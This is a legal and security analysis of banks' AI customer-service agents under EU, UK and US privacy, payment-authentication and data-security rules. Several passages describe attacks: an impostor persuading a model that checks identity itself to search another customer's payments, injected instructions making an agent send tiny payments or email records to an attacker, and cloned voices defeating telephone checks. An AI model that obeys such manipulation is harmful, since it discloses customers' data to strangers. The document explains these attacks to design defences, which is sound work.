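A warning that AI can make mistakes does not satisfy the accuracy principle. The EDPB's ChatGPT taskforce found in 2024 that such warnings are useful for transparency but insufficient for accuracy. The customer can demand a correction under article 16. The transcript is an accurate record of what the agent wrote, so the bank would normally keep it and attach a correction.

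An error matters more if the agent stores it in memory. If the agent wrongly records "customer gambles online", that entry may influence later answers, a fraud check or even a loan. The ICO warns that one inaccurate entry in an agent's memory can affect many decisions, and that the fix may range from a simple reset to repairing the model. A bank can limit the damage by having its own software copy the merchant's name from the ledger and storing only facts checked against the ledger.

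### When a refusal or a block is an automated decision

Article 22 of the EU GDPR prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing that have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person, with three exceptions. The decision may be necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law that provides suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. If a bank relies on the contract or consent, it must let the person reach a human, give their view and contest the decision.

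Article 22 does not apply when the customer tells the agent to block her card, because she has made the decision herself. In most cases it also does not apply when the agent declines to explain a payment, because the refusal has little effect on her. But a final refusal to refund a payment affects her legal rights, even if the amount is 84 euros, because payment law generally entitles her to her money back if she did not authorise the payment.

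Whether blocking an account has a significant effect depends on the consequences for the customer. If an agent suspects an impostor and locks the app until the customer confirms her identity on her phone, which takes a minute, the effect is probably not significant. A weekend freeze that leaves her rent unpaid does have a significant effect. European payment law lets banks block a card on suspicion of fraud, but it is less clear that it also lets them do so with no human involved in the decision.

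A decision still counts as automated if an employee is involved but cannot really change the outcome. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts by automated decision, because its staff had played little more than a symbolic part. Later that year the Court of Justice ruled in SCHUFA that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. If bank staff nearly always freeze the accounts that an AI agent flags, flagging an account may therefore be an automated decision too.

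Britain replaced article 22 of the UK GDPR with articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. A British bank can now make significant decisions solely by automated means on most lawful bases, provided it informs the customer and lets her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. A decision counts as solely automated if no human had a meaningful part in it. Decisions that use special category data remain tightly restricted.

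The 2025 Act lists "recognised legitimate interests", including the prevention of crime, that a bank can pursue without weighing them against the customer's interests. But the bank cannot rely on that list for a significant decision made solely by software. It needs another lawful basis, such as ordinary legitimate interests, to let an agent freeze accounts over suspected fraud without human involvement.

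The ICO is updating its guidance on automated decisions and preparing a code of practice on AI. In the EU, the Commission's Digital Omnibus would confirm that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it, according to Arendt's *EU Commission unveils Digital Omnibus*. The first Council draft dropped the proposed changes to article 22, and EDRi welcomed their removal in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

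### Fines that bear on banks

In December 2024, Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI 15 million euros, the largest relevant fine against a chatbot operator. It found that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate lawful basis, had not been transparent with users, had no proper age checks and had failed to notify the authority of the March 2023 leak of chat titles and payment details. A court in Rome reportedly annulled the fine in March 2026. The decision is therefore a weak precedent, but the complaint about notification would apply to any bank whose cache sent one customer's reply to another.

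The same authority fined Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, 5 million euros in 2025. Luka had not identified a lawful basis for its processing, its privacy notice was inadequate and it did not check users' ages. A bank knows its customers' ages, but it could also fail to identify a lawful basis if it launched an agent under a general privacy notice that does not cover transcripts, memory or monitoring.

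Two smaller German fines are closer to banking, although neither involved a chatbot. In 2023 Berlin's authority fined a bank 300,000 euros after its software rejected a credit card application from a man with a high income and a good credit rating. When he asked why, the bank gave him only general information about its scoring and would not explain his case. Hamburg's authority fined a financial company 492,000 euros in 2025 for similar failures. A bank whose agent refuses refunds would face the same problem if it could not work out the reasons from its records, since the agent's own explanation may be wrong.

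## What do United States financial privacy rules require?

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 is the main federal law on the privacy of American bank customers. It limits which outsiders a bank may share customer information with and requires the bank to keep that information secure. A bank can usually send account data to a model provider without asking the customer, but the provider may do little with the data except serve the bank. Federal regulators enforce these duties, and courts have consistently held that customers cannot sue under the Act.

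### What Regulation P protects

The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets out most of the privacy rules in Regulation P. They protect "nonpublic personal information", which mainly means identifiable information that a customer gives the bank to obtain a financial product, that results from her transactions, or that the bank otherwise obtains while serving her. *Privacy of Consumer Financial Information (Regulation P)* (2011), the government's online text on eCFR, gives examples that include balances, card purchases and the fact that someone is a customer. A hospital stay that she mentions in a chat with the bank's AI agent is probably covered too.

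Regulation P protects only individuals who use the bank for personal, family or household purposes. The Federal Reserve's *Frequently Asked Questions About Regulation P* (2001) confirms that it does not cover a sole trader with a business loan. An agent that serves only business customers would therefore not be subject to the regulation, although English bank confidentiality would cover the same conversations. A friend named in a payment reference has no rights under Regulation P unless he is also a consumer of the bank.

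The regulation excludes "blind data" that contain no personal identifiers such as names, addresses or account numbers. This exclusion helps a bank that sends the model placeholders in place of those identifiers, as Wells Fargo has described.

### The right to opt out

Before a bank gives nonpublic personal information to an unaffiliated company, it must normally send the customer a privacy notice and an opt-out notice, and give her a reasonable opportunity to object. Thirty days is enough in the regulation's examples. If she does nothing, the bank may share the information. Her silence would not count as consent under the GDPR or as written permission in Singapore.

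Regulation P does not override state laws that protect customers more strongly. California, for example, generally requires a bank to get a customer's explicit consent before sharing her information with an unaffiliated company, though it has its own exceptions for suppliers.

### Which exception covers a model provider?

A bank rarely needs to offer an opt-out before using a model provider, because several exceptions can apply. One covers companies that perform services for the bank. The CFPB's *Exception to opt out requirements for service providers and joint marketing* requires the bank to have given the customer its initial privacy notice and to have a contract that forbids the supplier from using the data for any purpose other than the one for which the bank disclosed it.

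A second exception covers disclosures connected with processing a transaction the customer requests or servicing her account. A third group of exceptions includes disclosures made with her consent, to prevent fraud, or for "resolving consumer disputes or inquiries".

Suppose an American customer, back from a trip to France, asks her bank's AI agent about a card payment of 84 euros. Answering her inquiry is part of servicing her account, and so is blocking the card if she asks. The bank therefore has good grounds for sending the payment record to the model provider.

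The Federal Reserve's staff concluded that a bank whose supplier fits more than one exception can rely on the processing and servicing exception alone, without the notice and contract clause that the service-provider exception requires. Their answer concerned a loan servicer, but it does not depend on the type of supplier. It remains valid until the CFPB replaces it.

Regulation P also does not generally require banks to send as little data as possible. If the agent's search tool returns ten payments when one would be enough, the bank may have a problem under the GDPR, but it probably complies with the American privacy rules.

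### What the provider may do with transcripts

A company that receives data under an exception may use the data only to carry out the activity for which it received them, although it can rely on other exceptions while doing so. The CFPB's *Limits on redisclosure and reuse of information* gives the example of a company that receives a customer list to process accounts. The company may disclose the list in response to a valid subpoena but may not use it for its own marketing. These limits apply directly to the recipient, even if it is not a financial institution.

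Neither the regulation nor the 2001 answers mention language models. Applied to a model provider, the limits probably work as follows.

| What the provider does | Does it fit the exceptions? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stores a chat so that the customer can continue it | Yes | Storage is part of the service |
| Checks chats for attacks on the bank's agent | Probably | The exceptions cover fraud prevention and the security of the bank's records |
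| Lets staff read chats to enforce its general usage policy | Unclear | The review also serves the provider and the public |
| Uses chats to improve this bank's agent | Probably | The bank receives the benefit, if its contract allows the use |
| Uses chats to train a model for all its customers | Probably not | The provider is improving its own product |

Keeping transcripts is the easiest of these to justify, because Regulation P sets no retention period. Monitoring for misuse partly serves the provider's own purposes, which raises the same difficulty as under Singapore's outsourcing exception. The provider could argue that monitoring is part of the ordinary course of business because no responsible company would run a model without it. No court or regulator appears to have settled this question.

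A provider might also remove the names from chats and train on what remains, because the regulation does not cover blind data. But removing the names would require the provider to process identifiable chats for its own benefit, which the regulation does not expressly allow or forbid. The bank should specify in its contract whether the provider may do this.

Federal law leaves one way for a provider to train on customer data. If the bank gives customers notice and a chance to opt out, it can disclose data outside the exceptions, and most limits on how the recipient uses the data no longer apply. In an example from the Federal Reserve's staff, a plumbing company that receives a lender's customer data this way may use it for marketing. By the same reasoning, a bank could let a provider train a general model on the chats of customers who had not opted out.

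The plumbing company may share the data only as the bank's privacy notice allows, and it must honor later opt-outs. A model provider would find both conditions difficult to meet, because a model trained on customer chats might repeat a customer's words to a stranger, and the provider could not easily remove one customer's chats from the model.

None of the exceptions covers an agent's disclosure of the French payment to the wrong customer. Regulation P defines a "nonaffiliated third party" as almost any person outside the bank's corporate group, so the other customer counts as one. The disclosure therefore appears to break the privacy rules, even though they were written mainly with deliberate sharing in mind. A regulator would more naturally treat it as a security failure.

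### Security rules for banks and non-banks

In 2001, the federal banking agencies issued enforceable guidelines to implement the Act's security requirements. Each bank must have a written security program, approved by its board, to protect customer information against unauthorised access that could cause a customer substantial harm or inconvenience. The bank must assess the risks, restrict access to authorised people, monitor its systems, train its staff and have independent people test or review the main controls.

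The guidelines also require a bank to have each supplier with access to customer information commit by contract to appropriate security measures. Federal Reserve staff note that this applies even where the privacy rules require no confidentiality clause. The supplier's controls must meet the same objectives as the bank's security program, but they do not have to copy it.

Some of the guidelines assume that a person is answering the customer. For instance, they tell banks to consider controls that stop employees from giving customer information to people who lie to get it. An AI agent is not an employee, but the general duty to prevent unauthorised access covers every system that holds customer information. The Federal Reserve's staff repeatedly warn banks that a caller asking about an account may be an impostor, and someone typing into a chat may be one too.

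A separate part of the Act makes it a crime to obtain customer information from a financial institution by making false statements to its "officer, employee, or agent". Congress wrote this provision in 1999 with human agents in mind, so it is uncertain whether lying to software counts. Prosecutors could also use computer crime and fraud laws.

Non-banks, such as mortgage brokers and many payment apps, follow the Safeguards Rule of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). This rule is more specific than the banks' guidelines and generally requires encryption, multi-factor authentication for anyone who accesses the company's systems, and logs of what authorised users do. A company without continuous monitoring must run a simulated attack on its systems every year and scan them for weaknesses every six months. Companies with information on fewer than 5,000 consumers are exempt from some of these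 requirements.

The Safeguards Rule also requires companies to dispose of customer information within two years of last using it to serve the customer, unless they have a legitimate business or legal reason to keep it. A non-bank that kept chats for as long as Starling does would need such a reason. Many apps that look like banks are run by non-banks working with a partner bank, so both sets of security rules can affect the same agent.

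### Does one wrong answer have to be reported?

American banks must report serious computer incidents to their federal regulator within 36 hours of determining that a reportable incident has occurred. Pape (2026), in *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*, describes this duty as still in force. The rule covers incidents that materially disrupt, or are reasonably likely to materially disrupt, the bank's operations, its services to a material portion of its customers, or a major business line.

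Separate guidance from 2005 applies to "sensitive customer information", which generally means a name, address or telephone number together with something like a Social Security number, a full account or card number, or a password. The term also covers combinations of details that would give someone access to the account.

| Duty | Trigger | Deadline | One payment shown to the wrong customer |
|---|---|---|---|
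| Bank tells its regulator of a serious incident | Material disruption, actual or reasonably likely | 36 hours | Not reportable |
| Bank tells its regulator of a data incident | Unauthorised access to sensitive customer information | As soon as possible | Reportable only if the reply included sensitive details |
| Bank tells the customer | Misuse of sensitive information has happened or is reasonably possible | As soon as possible | Depends on the details and on who saw them |
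| Non-bank tells the FTC | Unauthorised acquisition of unencrypted data on at least 500 consumers | 30 days after discovery | Not reportable |

A reply that shows only a date, a merchant and the last four digits of a card would therefore trigger none of these federal duties. If the reply included the customer's name and full account number, the bank would have to tell its regulator, because the 2005 guidance sets no minimum number of victims. Its duty to tell the customer would depend on the risk of misuse. That risk is low if the reply went to an unrelated customer who reported the mistake and closed the chat, but higher if an impostor persuaded the agent to reveal the number.

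If a fault showed thousands of people each other's payments but the bank's services kept running, the 36-hour rule might not apply. It could apply if the bank had to switch off its whole app to stop the leak, because that would interrupt service. In Europe, the GDPR's 72-hour deadline depends instead on the risk to the people whose data leaked.

The 36-hour rule has the same gap for suppliers. A company that provides covered services to a bank must warn it promptly about an incident likely to disrupt those services for four hours or more, but the rule doesn't require it to report a leak of stored prompts that causes no disruption. Under the 2005 guidance, a bank's contracts should require suppliers to notify it of unauthorised access. A bank should check that its contract with the model provider includes this requirement.

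### The 2023 report on chatbots

The CFPB published *Chatbots in consumer finance* on 6 June 2023, according to Orrick's *CFPB highlights problems with chatbots in banking* (2023). The report found that all ten of the largest American commercial banks used chatbots and that about 37% of the population had dealt with one in 2022. Most of it concerns poor service, such as customers who could not reach a person or whose disputes the chatbots did not recognise.

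The CFPB noted that customers often type personal details into a chat to prove who they are, and concluded that banks should treat chat logs as sensitive consumer information and protect them from intruders. It also warned that fraudsters could program one chatbot to extract personal information from another, and that a language model might reveal personal data it was trained on. It called for rigorous security testing and thorough audits of outside suppliers.

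Its main example of a breach was Ticketmaster UK, which used a chatbot from Inbenta Technologies on its payments page. In 2018 attackers put malicious code on Inbenta's servers and recorded what customers entered. The attack affected 9.4 million people and exposed 60,000 payment cards. As in most of the later incidents on record, the attackers did not need to manipulate a language model.

When the CFPB announced the report, it said a chatbot could put a bank in breach of federal law by failing to protect customers' privacy and data. However, the CFPB states in an endnote that it did not intend the report to impose obligations or interpret any law.

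The CFPB has not formally withdrawn its chatbot report, as far as its public notices show. In May 2025 it withdrew 67 guidance documents, and the list in the Federal Register (2025) does not include the report. The list does include Circular 2022-04, in which the CFPB explained that weak data security could be an unfair practice under consumer protection law. The report cites that circular for a financial institution's duty to keep personal information safe.

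Withdrawing the circular did not change the law it interpreted, and state attorneys general can still enforce that law. But the CFPB announced that it was reducing its own enforcement to what statutes require. Its 2016 guidance on overseeing service providers was still active in April 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*.

The bureau's more recent actions suggest that the report poses little risk to banks. Ncontracts' *July 2026 Regulatory Update* (2026) describes a fintech company that failed to send customers' rent and mortgage payments and gave them poor service through AI chatbots. The CFPB worked with the company on refunds and brought no formal enforcement action. Ncontracts also reports that the bureau has removed thousands of pages from its website since May 2026. The CFPB report's advice on chat logs remains sensible, but a bank's duty to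 protect them comes from the Gramm-Leach-Bliley security rules.

### When a chat supplier becomes an eavesdropper

Customers cannot sue under Gramm-Leach-Bliley, but they can sue under California's wiretap law, the Invasion of Privacy Act of 1967. Section 631 forbids reading a communication in transit without the consent of all parties, or helping someone else do so. A successful plaintiff can claim $5,000 for each violation without proving any loss, so 100,000 unlawful interceptions could in theory cost $500 million.

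A bank cannot eavesdrop on its own conversation with a customer, so disputes are usually about whether its supplier did. Some courts treat the supplier as the company's tool, much like a tape recorder. In Graham v. Noom (2021), a federal court in California took this view of a supplier whose software recorded visits to a dieting company's website, because the supplier had only stored the data for its client.

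Other courts ask whether the supplier could use the conversation for its own purposes, even if it doesn't. A federal court adopted this test in Javier v. Assurance IQ (2023), and another applied it to AI in Ambriz v. Google in February 2025. The plaintiffs in Ambriz had called companies including Verizon and Hulu, whose call centres used a Google service that transcribed calls and suggested replies to staff. The court refused to dismiss the case because the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Google could use their calls to improve its AI models.

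Google had argued that its terms did not allow such use without its clients' permission. The ruling is a problem for banks because many providers make the same promise. Under a strict version of the capability test, a provider that could train on chats with the bank's permission is already a potential eavesdropper. A bank has a stronger defense if its contract rules out training altogether and technical limits restrict the provider's access.

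In August 2025 another federal court let a similar claim proceed in Taylor v. ConverseNow. The plaintiff had ordered a Domino's pizza by telephone through an AI assistant that ConverseNow supplied. The assistant is closer to a bank's agent because it held the conversation itself. The court considered it plausible that ConverseNow could use callers' words to improve its own products.

These early rulings were about what the plaintiffs had alleged, and plaintiffs have had more difficulty when they needed evidence. In Gutierrez v. Converse (2025), a federal appeals court ruled for a shoe company whose website chat ran on Salesforce software, because there was no evidence that Salesforce had read the messages in transit. One judge would also have held that the section's ban on tapping telephone wires does not apply to internet messages.

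The requirement that someone read the message in transit may help banks. If the customer's question reaches the bank's server before the bank sends a copy to the model provider, the bank can argue that the message had already arrived. That argument is weaker if the provider runs the chat window or the telephone line and receives the customer's words first.

Two cases have involved Capital One, though neither concerned a language-model agent. In Gladstone v. Amazon Web Services (2024), a Capital One customer sued Amazon, alleging that its call-centre service had recorded and analysed her calls to the bank. A federal court in Seattle let her claim proceed under the capability test. In Shah v. Capital One (2025), customers sued the bank over tracking tools on its website, and a federal court in California allowed several of their privacy claims to continue.

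The simplest defence is the customer's consent, which the bank has to obtain before the conversation starts. A notice beside the text box should state that the bank records the chat and that an outside company processes it. An opt-in screen with the same wording would be stronger evidence of consent.

### When a court stops deletion

A court can order a provider to keep data that it has promised to delete. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023. The Times and other publishers wanted chat records that might show ChatGPT reproducing their articles. On 13 May 2025, a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had asked it to delete.

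The order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts and businesses that used OpenAI's API on standard terms. A bank using the API on those terms might have told customers that OpenAI would delete their chats after 30 days, but OpenAI would instead have kept them for months because of a dispute about newspaper articles. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but the district judge upheld the order in June. According to OpenAI, the order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise customers or API customers with zero data retention.

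OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, after the parties agreed to lift it. It kept the logs it had already saved under the order. In November the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and the district judge upheld that decision in January 2026. The sample came from consumer accounts, so it did not include a bank's API traffic.

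Regulation P would not have protected a bank's customers from such an order, because it lets banks and their suppliers disclose information in response to judicial process. Zero data retention protects them much better, since a provider cannot preserve a chat it never stored, but Anthropic no longer offers it by default for its most capable models. Logs kept in the bank's own cloud account would be harder to reach in lawsuits against the provider, although a court could still order the bank to preserve them in a case involving the bank.

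## How must the bank check who is asking?

Before its agent explains the 84 euro payment, the bank must confirm that the person asking is the customer, that she may see this record, and that the agent may do what she asks. European law regulates the identity check in detail. Access to records and the agent's powers depend mostly on permissions the bank sets.

A person can pass one of these checks and fail another. A customer's husband can prove who he is but has no right to see an account in her sole name. The customer is allowed to read her own statements, but the bank might not let its agent email them to an outside address.

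In American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, Meena Athinathan of the consulting firm Cognizant adds a check on whether the customer meant the agent to do what it did. She was discussing agents that customers bring to the bank themselves, but her point also applies to a bank's own agent when someone is pressuring the customer.

### Strong customer authentication in the EU

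The second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) requires strong customer authentication when a customer views a payment account online, makes an electronic payment, or does anything else remotely that carries a risk of fraud or abuse. Technical standards from 2018 add the details and exemptions. Britain kept a similar system after leaving the EU.

Under one exemption, a customer who passed a two-factor check within the last 180 days may log in with a single factor, such as a PIN, if she can then see only her balance and the last 90 days of payments. This exemption is important for a bank's agent because a customer could log in this way and then start a chat.

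| Request to the agent | Does she need a two-factor check? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Explain last week's payment of 84 euros | No | The payment is within the 90 days |
| Explain a payment from five months ago | Yes | The exemption does not cover older payments |
| Block my card | Probably not | A block reduces the risk of fraud |
| Change my phone number | Yes | An impostor could use the change to take over the account |
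| Send 900 euros to my landlord | Yes, unless a payment exemption applies | The check must cover this amount and this payee |
| Explain my mortgage rate | Not under PSD2 | A mortgage is not a payment account |

An agent whose search tool covers a full year of payments could therefore take the bank outside the exemption without anyone noticing. The tool needs to check how the customer logged in and withhold records of older payments until she completes the second factor.

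For a remote payment, the authentication code must match a specific amount and payee, and the bank must show both to the customer. If either changes afterwards, the code becomes invalid. This stops malicious text from redirecting a transfer after the customer has approved it. It does not help if the model put the attacker's account into the original payment order, because the code will then match that account. The customer has to notice the wrong name on the confirmation screen, so the bank's software should take that name from the payment order and not from the model's reply.

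The caps on exempt payments limit financial losses but do little to protect confidentiality. A bank may skip the two-factor check for a remote payment of up to 30 euros if the exempt payments since the last check total no more than 100 euros or number no more than five. An injected instruction could make the agent send one cent to the attacker with the customer's balance in the payment reference. If the bank counts only the total amount, this could happen thousands of times. The exemptions are optional, so a bank can require a two-factor check for every payment its agent prepares to a new payee.

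### The regulation that will replace PSD2

The EU is replacing these rules with a payment services regulation. The European Parliament's economic committee approved the negotiated text by 50 votes to 2 in May 2026 (Agence Europe, *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform*, 2026). The Council approved it by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). Parliament still has to hold its second reading. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the new rules will apply 21 months after they enter into force, so banks are unlikely to have to follow them before late 2028.

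The final compromise text in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) keeps strong customer authentication largely unchanged. It expressly adds changes to passwords, contact details and spending limits to the actions that need a two-factor check. Banks could also use two physical or behavioural traits together, such as a face and a fingerprint, if they can show the national authority that the two are independent and equally secure.

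The larger change is that a bank would have to check each payment for signs of fraud before carrying it out, and refund the customer if it could not show her that it had done so. Berryman's *The monitoring you have to prove* (2026) concludes that a correctly answered authentication request would no longer be enough. The monitoring would have to take account of the log of any software the bank supplies to the customer, presumably including its AI agent.

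It is less clear whether a bank could use the conversation itself. The text limits monitoring to listed types of data, such as payment history, device details and "session data". Suppose a customer types that a man from the fraud department has told her to move her savings. Her words are the best available warning, but chat transcripts are not on the list. A bank could argue that the transcripts count as information on the payer.

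### The American guidance and New York's rule

The FFIEC, the council through which American federal supervisors coordinate bank examinations, set out their approach in *Authentication and Access to Financial Institution Services and Systems* (2021). The guidance replaced documents from 2005 and 2011 and creates no new legal requirements.

The supervisors do not list the situations that need two factors, as the European rules do. Each bank assesses its own risks, but the supervisors consider a single factor inadequate for high-risk transactions, even with other safeguards. Whether a transaction is high-risk depends partly on the sensitivity and amount of the information involved. On that basis, a request to see a year of payments could justify a stronger check than a question about one payment, even though neither moves any money.

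The guidance also counts applications and service accounts (the logins that programs use) as "users" of a bank's systems. The supervisors wrote it before banks had language-model agents, but the definition fits such agents well. The agent is then itself a user, so under the principle of least privilege it should have only the access it needs for its task. The guidance also recommends logs that let a bank reconstruct what happened.

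New York's cybersecurity regulation, Part 500, is binding on companies licensed under the state's banking, insurance or financial services laws, according to Debevoise's *Managing Cybersecurity Risks Arising from AI* (2024). It generally does not cover national banks, because they have federal charters. Since November 2025, it has required multi-factor authentication for anyone who accesses a covered company's information systems, with some relief for small companies. A company's chief information security officer can approve an equally secure alternative in writing.

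The state's Department of Financial Services published a letter on AI in October 2024. The letter applies the existing regulation and adds no requirements, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2024). The department lists realistic, interactive audio and video that imitates a particular person among the main threats (PropertyCasualty360, 2024). It advises companies to consider avoiding authentication by voice, video or text message, and to use methods that deepfakes cannot imitate, such as digital certificates and physical security keys. It also includes customers among those who need multi-factor authentication.

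None of these rules specifies where in an agent's software the identity check must happen, although the location largely determines whether a persuasive stranger can get past it.

### If the model checks identity

Suppose a bank offers its agent on a public web page with no login. In the system instructions, the bank tells the model to ask for a date of birth and postcode before it discusses an account, but the search tool accepts any customer number.

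The customer's former partner opens the chat and gives her name and date of birth. He gets the postcode wrong because she has moved. He says that the bank's records must be out of date, that a branch employee has already confirmed his identity, and that he needs to know tonight whether the payment of 84 euros was fraud. The model treats the story as true and writes a tool call, in effect "find card payments of 84.00 euros for customer 4471". The bank's software runs it, and the reply includes the merchant's town, which gives him a good idea of where she lives.

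The software could not detect the problem because the model would have written exactly the same tool call if the real customer had answered both questions correctly. The service account behind the tool can open every customer's record, so the model's judgement is the only barrier. Security engineers call this a confused deputy, a program with broad powers that someone without those powers tricks into using them.

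Requiring the model to write "identity verified" before each search doesn't help, because a model misled by an impostor will write it anyway. An ordinary program that compares the person's answers with the customer's record is more useful because it will reject a wrong postcode whatever the person says, though someone such as the customer's former partner can still find out the right one.

### If the session limits the search

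When the customer logs in, the bank's server creates a session credential, a string of characters that stands for her customer number, the accounts she may see, the actions she may take and an expiry time. The string stays in the bank's software and never enters the prompt, so nobody can get the model to reveal it.

The search tool has fields for an amount and a date, but none for a customer number. When the model writes a tool call, the software attaches the credential separately. The records system itself checks the credential and searches only the records the credential covers.

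The difference can be put in a short formula. Let *Q*(*m*) be the records that match the model's request *m*, and *R*(*c*) the records that the logged-in customer *c* may see. The tool returns

*Q*(*m*) ∩ *R*(*c*),

the records that belong to both sets. In the design without a login, the tool returns all of *Q*(*m*). An attacker's words can change *m*, but *c* comes from the login.

If a customer's former partner logs in as himself and fully persuades the model to look up her payments, the model may request them, but the search covers only his own records and finds nothing. If he does not log in, the agent has no credential to search with and can answer only general questions.

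This protection works only if the same limit applies to every route to customer data, including document searches, saved replies and the agent's memory. If even one tool still runs under a service account with unrestricted access, the agent can again reach other customers' data. The credential should also grant permission for actions separately from access to records, so that an agent allowed to explain a payment is not automatically allowed to make one.

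### What the session limit does not stop

A session credential works for whoever holds the session, even if that person is not the customer. The former partner may pick up the customer's unlocked phone, or an attacker may run a program inside her logged-in browser, as the researchers did at the unnamed business bank. The European technical standards require banks to end an online session after five minutes without activity, but an intruder can keep it open by continuing to chat. The bank could limit the damage by requiring a new fingerprint or PIN check before the agent reveals older payments or changes contact details.

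It also doesn't protect a customer who is acting under pressure. If an abusive partner stands beside her and tells her what to type, the identity, records and permissions are all correct. The agent may make matters worse, because it can list every payment to a lawyer or a women's refuge in seconds, when finding them used to mean scrolling through statements. Banks could let customers switch the agent off or restrict how far back it searches, and make the restriction slow to reverse.

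The remaining weakness is that a tool limited to *R*(*c*) can still do too much. *R*(*c*) includes all of the customer's own payments, so a search for one payment could return ten, and an injected instruction could email them to an attacker. The bank can narrow the permitted records for each task and allow emails only to the address already on file. Changing that address should then require a new two-factor check. The Instagram assistant in effect had no such check, because it sent reset links to any address a user gave.

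### Telephone agents

Telephone callers do not log in first, and they can fake the number that the bank sees. Many banks still identify them by their voices or by questions about personal details. An AI agent that answers the telephone may therefore use the weaker design, in which the model decides whether callers are who they claim to be.

European payment law is also less clear about phone calls. PSD2 requires strong authentication when a customer accesses an account "online", which does not obviously include a call. The new regulation would exempt telephone orders placed by non-digital means, though the bank would still have to require some form of authentication. A caller speaks to an AI agent just as she would to an employee, but software immediately turns her words into data. The compromise text does not address this case, so a bank that relies on the exemption risks its supervisor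 treating the call as a digital order.

Data protection law applies in either case. In 2019 Germany's federal data protection authority fined the telecoms company 1&1 9.55 million euros because its call centre gave out information to callers who knew a customer's name and date of birth. One customer's former partner had used these details to get the customer's new phone number. A court in Bonn reduced the fine to 900,000 euros the following year but agreed that the company had broken the GDPR.

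Questions about personal details don't stop a caller who knows the customer well, and data breaches have made the answers available to strangers too. Questions about recent payments are somewhat better, but a joint account holder knows those answers, and an agent that reacts differently to right and wrong guesses can reveal which are right.

Cloned voices can fool voice recognition, which once looked like a good alternative. The system compares each caller's voice with a stored numerical description of the customer's voice, or voiceprint. In 2023 Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo tested it with cloned voices, from which they had removed the features that give away computer-generated speech. A single four-second attack on the voice authentication in Amazon Connect, a call-centre service, succeeded about 10% of the time, and the rate rose above 40% within 30 seconds.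 Some simpler systems accepted the clone in up to 99% of cases after six attempts.

These results are more than three years old, and both cloning and detection have improved since. They still show that a bank needs to limit repeated attempts and should not accept a matching voice as proof on its own. Having a person take the call would not solve the problem, because Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid found in 2025 that listeners took a cloned voice for the same person as the original about 80% of the time.

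Loss figures rarely separate voice cloning from other fraud. American consumers reported losing $12.5 billion to fraud of all kinds in 2024, 25% more than the year before, according to Federal Trade Commission figures cited by American Banker. The FBI's total was above $16.6 billion. Neither figure separates out the money criminals obtained by using a cloned voice to get past a bank's telephone system.

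A stronger arrangement moves the identity check out of the conversation. The bank's system sends a request to the customer's app, she approves it with her fingerprint, and the server creates a session credential for that call. From then on, the telephone agent works under the same limits as the chat. This step-up check can depend on the request:

- General questions need no check.
- Blocking a card can follow a weak check, because a wrongful block is usually less harmful than a delay.
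- Account details, transfers and changes of contact information need the approval in the app.

Fraudsters can still exploit such a check by calling the customer and the bank at the same time. They tell the customer they are from the bank and ask her to approve the request on her phone. The request should therefore state what it is for, with wording such as "Someone is calling us and wants to see your payments. Is it you?" A code sent by text message is weaker because she can read it out to the fraudster.

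Under the EU compromise text, banks must offer customers without a smartphone another way to identify themselves, free of charge, and help them if they ask, but banks do not have to provide devices. The exception is customers who have agreed to use a bank only through its app. A voice agent could be particularly useful to people who find apps difficult, so requiring customers to identify themselves through an app would defeat much of the agent's purpose.

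### Joint accounts, attorneys and carers

Many people have a right to see part of a customer's information, so the bank needs to know both who has logged in and whose account they want to see. A single customer number in the session is not enough to identify both. In the formula, *R*(*c*) becomes *R*(*a*, *c*), the records of customer *c* that person *a* may see.

The table shows how this usually works in England. The exact rights depend on the bank's terms and on the document that grants the authority.

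| Person asking | What they may usually see | What the agent should withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Joint account holder | Every payment on the joint account | The other holder's own accounts, new address and chats |
| Attorney for property and financial affairs | Accounts covered by the power of attorney | Accounts outside it, and personal remarks the attorney does not need |
| Attorney for health and welfare only | Nothing | All account information |
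| Carer with a third-party mandate | Accounts named in the mandate | Everything else |
| Carer who uses the customer's password | Nothing, unless they have separate authority | All account information, although the bank may not notice |

If the 84 euros came from a joint account and the former partner is still a joint holder, the agent can tell him about the payment without disclosing it to the wrong person. But the customer may have told the agent, "I've moved to Lyon, so that might be my new supermarket." If the bank files the agent's memory by account instead of by person, the agent could repeat that explanation to the former partner.

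An attorney is someone a customer has appointed to act for her under a power of attorney. In England, the document must be registered before use, and the customer can allow a financial attorney to act while she still has mental capacity. If she appoints two attorneys to act "jointly", they must agree on every decision, so the AI agent must not make a transfer on the instructions of one. If she appoints them "jointly and severally", either can act alone. The bank's staff should record this distinction once as a permission that software can enforce, even though a model might interpret the document correctly.

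A third-party mandate is a simpler instruction that lets someone else use an account. It normally lapses when the customer loses the capacity to manage her own money, which is often when a carer needs access most. Some carers then use her password. The agent would treat the carer as the customer and might discuss the customer's debts, her medical payments or an earlier chat about the carer. Giving the carer a separate login with limited rights protects the customer better, but only if the bank makes it easy to get.

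Authority can also end suddenly. A customer can cancel a mandate at any time while she has capacity, and a power of attorney ends when she dies. A credential created before then would still carry the old permissions unless the bank cancels open sessions or checks the current permissions at every tool call.

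## What if the customer's own AI agent logs in?

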